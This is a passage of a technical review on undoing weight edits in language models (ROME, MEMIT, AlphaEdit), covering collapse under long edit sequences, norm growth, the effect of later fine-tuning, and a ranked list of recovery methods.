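| Detaching all added modules | No | No | Unchanged original weights |
| Detaching one added module | No | Yes, between the inputs that trigger each edit | A record of which edits share a module |
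| Inverse edit | No | Yes, unless it finds the exact old value | The original object |
| Cutting singular components | No | Yes, between the edit and whatever produces the old answer | A prominent edit and a surviving fact |
| Gates on singular vectors | No | Yes, between edits to reverse and edits to keep | A list of the edits to reverse and a good reference model |
| Subtracting a task vector from a model that never contained it | Not strictly, but it helps | Yes, between tasks | A task vector from separate fine-tuning |
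| Removing training data with a local posterior | A nearly quadratic log-posterior near the trained weights | Yes, between individual weights if F is diagonal | The harmful examples |

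## What repeated edits and later training do to recovery

Most experiments on undoing edits start from a model that has received between one and a thousand edits and no other changes. Models in use may receive many more edits and further training, and both affect which repairs still work.

### Collapse after a single edit

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* counted how often a single CounterFact edit breaks a fresh copy of a model. ROME edits broke GPT-2 XL 77 times, GPT-J 85 times and Llama 2 (7 billion weights) 21 times, which is at most about 0.4% of the dataset for any one model. In the worst GPT-2 XL case, perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 45% to zero.

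The usual locality test can miss a large rise in perplexity. One edit, which attributed Apple's product Motion to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score even though it raised the model's perplexity to 6,275.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found such edits in long sequences and named them disabling edits. They broke the model even when they were made first, so earlier edits weren't the cause. They came from the mixed keys in ROME's code, though the paper attributed them to a fundamental limitation of ROME. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J with the original code and with the corrected version, r-ROME. Afterward, the new object was more probable than the old one on 62.4% of edit prompts with the original code and on 97.9% with r-ROME.

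The correction removes the sudden collapses but not the gradual damage. r-ROME's neighbourhood score was 80.6% when each edit was made to its own copy of the model, and 59.5% after 5,000 edits to the same copy. Its updates also grew steadily larger. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli call the gradual decline an inherent limitation of ROME. The facts that used to cause collapse also remain hard to edit. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* reports that corrected edits to those facts carried over to 17% of paraphrases on GPT-2 XL, compared with 42% for other facts.

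ROME's code can't explain the trouble that other editors have with long sequences of edits. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* also made 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama 2. The model's perplexity started at 37.3 and ended at 37.5 with ROME, 100 with MEMIT, about 2,200 with constrained fine-tuning and about 45,000 with MEND.

### Why the weights keep growing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, worked out how each edit changes the size of the edited matrix. If we leave out the matrix C for simplicity, a ROME edit that changes the output for a key k from $v_{\text{old}}$ to $v_{\text{new}}$ gives

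$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

In the 2 × 2 example, the edit replaces (1, 0) with (0, 2), so the squared norm rises from 2 to 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The norm grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces.

If new values always had the same length, the growth would level off. But Liu and colleagues found that the search for a new value returns longer vectors as the matrix grows. Suppose that the squared lengths of new and old values are about $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ times $\|W\|^2$, plus constants, and that $1/\|k\|^2$ is about K. Each edit then multiplies the squared norm by roughly

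$$R = 1 + K(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

Because $s_{\text{new}}$ is larger than $s_{\text{old}}$, the growth is exponential. At R = 1.01, for example, the squared norm would double about every 70 edits. The norms that Liu and colleagues measured during MEMIT edits to Llama 3 and GPT-J fit this pattern well. Current editors show this proportionality, but it doesn't follow from the editing formula, so choosing values differently could avoid it.

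Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. The norm of the edited matrices doubled with AlphaEdit and grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports growth with all four editing methods tested on GPT-2 XL, while the norms of the other matrices stayed the same. A defender could use that difference to find the edited layers.

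Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues argue that growth in the edited matrix helps the edits succeed, because a larger matrix produces larger outputs, which outweigh those of other layers. If so, an original fact that survives in those other layers has less and less influence on the answer.

They also found that editors overshoot, making edited facts too probable. The unedited Llama 3 gave facts it knew an average probability of 49%, but edited facts got 75% with AlphaEdit and 99% with EMMET, the batch version of ROME. Stopping the search as soon as the new object became the most likely token reduced AlphaEdit's average to 33% and raised its success rate after 10,000 edits from 72.7% to 88.4%. Inverse edits overshoot in the same way, so this stopping rule might help them bring the model closer to its original state, but that needs testing.

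### How long sequences affect each repair

Subtracting a complete set of stored updates still works, even on a collapsed model. Only the rounding errors increase, roughly in proportion to the size of the weights.

Removing one early edit while keeping the rest gets harder with every edit that follows, because each later update slightly changes the output at the early edit's key. If the later keys each overlap with the early one by 1/80, which is typical for a matrix with 6,400 inputs, and the changes have equal size and random directions, then after n later edits they add up to about $\sqrt{n}/80$ of one edit's change. This is 12.5% after 100 edits and 100% after 6,400. The total is probably larger in real sequences, because the keys of related subjects overlap more and updates grow as editing continues.

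Inverse edits work less well when keys shift, which happens with editors that change several layers. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that principal directions in the model drift rapidly as edits accumulate, especially those with low variance. AlphaEdit writes its edits into low-variance directions of the original keys, so a projection computed once at the start may gradually come to protect the wrong directions. After such drift, an inverse edit can't fully cancel the old update.

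Removing singular components can undo edits only if the edits stand out from an otherwise intact matrix. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Llama 3 through 20 rounds of 100 MEMIT edits each. Editing success and general abilities held up for about ten rounds, then fell quickly, and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. By then, the matrix's dominant singular vectors were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

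The updates from 2,000 edits can occupy up to 2,000 of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions. Removing all of those dimensions would also remove whatever the original matrix did along them. Youssef and colleagues still restored between 49% and 81% of next tokens after 1,000 sequential edits, but the decline in Zhang and colleagues' experiment began at about that number.

### Long sequences without collapse

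Newer editors can make far more edits before the model fails, so collapse is a limit of particular editors rather than of weight editing in general. Liu and colleagues rescale each new value vector to the length typical of edits to the original model. This postponed MEMIT's collapse on Llama 3 from about 400 edits to 1,500, and AlphaEdit's from about 4,000 to more than 21,000, when edits were made one at a time. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues combined their stopping rule with a penalty on norm growth and made 10,000 edits without loss on general benchmarks. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports runs of 500,000 and 2 million edits with StableEdit.

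A stable model can still differ greatly from the original. After 20,877 CounterFact edits, Liu and colleagues' version of Llama 3 gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 98% of edit prompts, but its neighbourhood score had fallen from 89.8% to 60.4%.

Some of these methods may also make an unwanted edit harder to remove using the weights alone. REVIVE, by Zhang and colleagues, deletes every part of an update that involves the original matrix's dominant singular directions, so those components stay exactly as they were. Someone who repairs the matrix by removing its largest components first will therefore remove original content before reaching the edit, unless the edit is larger than those components. This follows from the algebra but still needs an experimental test.

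### Fine-tuning an edited model

Fine-tuning on unrelated data removes some edits and leaves others. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this in 254 configurations in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them, mostly on commonsense questions. They used ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The table gives the success rate for 1,000 zsRE edits, in percent.

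| Editor and model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning all the weights hardly affected GPT-J's edits but removed most of Llama 2's, so it does not reliably remove edits. Larger sets of edits usually lost more. LoRA reduced the success rate of 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J from 96.6% to 66.5%. DoRA reduced the success rate of 1,000 MEND edits by about 18 percentage points on each of the four models.

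The exact survival rates are uncertain because the reported figures appear to conflict. According to the abstract, fine-tuning turned 25.27% of successful AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J into failures. That figure comes from the LoRA test with 10,000 edits, where the success rate fell from 89.8% to 50.0%. If both success rates count whole edits, at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed.

AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile because the fine-tuning data activate directions that were nearly unused in the Wikipedia sample from which AlphaEdit computed its null space. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning can freely change the null space because changes there don't affect the training loss. That explanation is less likely, because the gradient is zero along any direction that doesn't affect the loss, so plain gradient descent leaves that direction unchanged.

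When an edit disappears, the original answer doesn't always return. In one example, the original model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked was Paris, the edit changed it to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning changed it to London. In another, the answer for a television programme's country of origin went from India to Poland and back to India. Cheng and colleagues say that the fine-tuned model often gives a more common word of a similar kind, but they don't give a count.

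Fine-tuning can make a failed edit work. After one batch of edits, the model gave Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as "United States" instead of the intended "English". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits in the batch had been suppressing "English" and that fine-tuning removed those edits.

They also report that fine-tuning only the edited layers, or only the other layers, removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on CounterFact, the edit success rates after fine-tuning were 57.8% for the edited layers, 60.3% for the other layers and 90.55% for all layers. But 90.55% is also the figure they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, and the corresponding figure for Llama 2 is 56.9%. The results for 100 edits match in the same way. If the comparison used the wrong model's numbers, training selected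 layers offers no advantage for removing edits.

### Subtracting an update after further training

A stored update no longer leads back to the original weights once training has continued. If D is the update and T the change that later training made to the same matrix, subtracting D gives

$$(W + D + T) - D = W + T$$

This also may not be the model that the same training would have produced from the original, because T depends on the edited weights that training started from.

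Suppose training removed half the edit and changed nothing else, so that T = −½D. In the 2 × 2 example, the key (1, 0) originally gave (1, 0), and the edit changed this to (0, 2). After training, the key gives (0.5, 1). Subtracting D then gives (1.5, −1), which is as far from the original output as (0.5, 1) was, but in the opposite direction.

The size of the overshoot depends on how strongly the training data constrain the edited direction. Assume that the training loss is quadratic and that plain gradient descent takes n steps of size η. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the fraction of the edit that survives is

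$$\rho = (1 - \eta h)^n$$

If a fraction ρ of an edit D survives later training along some direction, subtracting all of D leaves an error of −(1 − ρ)D in that direction, relative to the original model trained in the same way. Where the loss is flat, the whole edit survives and subtraction removes it exactly. When the learning rate η times the curvature h is 0.01, only 37% of the edit survives 100 steps, so subtraction overshoots by 63% of the edit.

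Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations much more than editing did, and in nearly perpendicular directions. This suggests that T mostly doesn't reverse D, but activations are only indirect evidence about weights, and the study measured whether edits survived, not what subtracting them does. A safer procedure is to subtract D from a checkpoint saved just before the training and then repeat the training.

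LoRA is a special case because T stays in a separate module. An edit that LoRA seems to have removed is therefore still in the matrix, and its effect returns if someone detaches the module. A repairer who has a record of D can recover W by detaching the module and subtracting D. Once someone has merged the module into the matrix, the repairer needs records of both D and T.

Merging models, quantising weights (storing them with fewer bits) and pruning them (setting some to zero) can also make a stored update inaccurate. For example, an equal average of the edited and original models contains only ½D, so subtracting all of D would overshoot. The closest evidence on pruning and recovery is the mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, but that mask, unlike ordinary pruning, is trained to restore answers.

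### An order of preference

The evidence supports the following order for anyone who may need to undo an edit:

1. Keep the original checkpoint, and save another before each round of fine-tuning. Loading a checkpoint works even after a collapse. Anyone who wants to keep later edits or training can redo them from there.
2. Keep a log of every change, in order. For each edit, it should contain the request, the exact version of the editing code, any random text snippets and the actual difference in the weights. Very long sequences make the differences expensive to store. Two million edits in batches of 100 could require 16 billion numbers for a single GPT-2 XL matrix, more than ten times the size of the model. Regular checkpoints and the list of requests then take less space.
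3. Put edits that are likely to be temporary in removable modules, with a record of which edits share a module.
4. If the records are gone but the original fact is known, make an inverse edit. Because it tends to overshoot, the repairer should also check neighbouring facts and perplexity.
5. If the edited fact is unknown, cut the largest singular components. This works best after single ROME edits. It also removes wanted edits, and selective methods had mixed results in models with 1,000 edits.
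6. Use fine-tuning on unrelated data only as a last resort. It gives no control over which edits disappear, and a third answer may replace the edited one.
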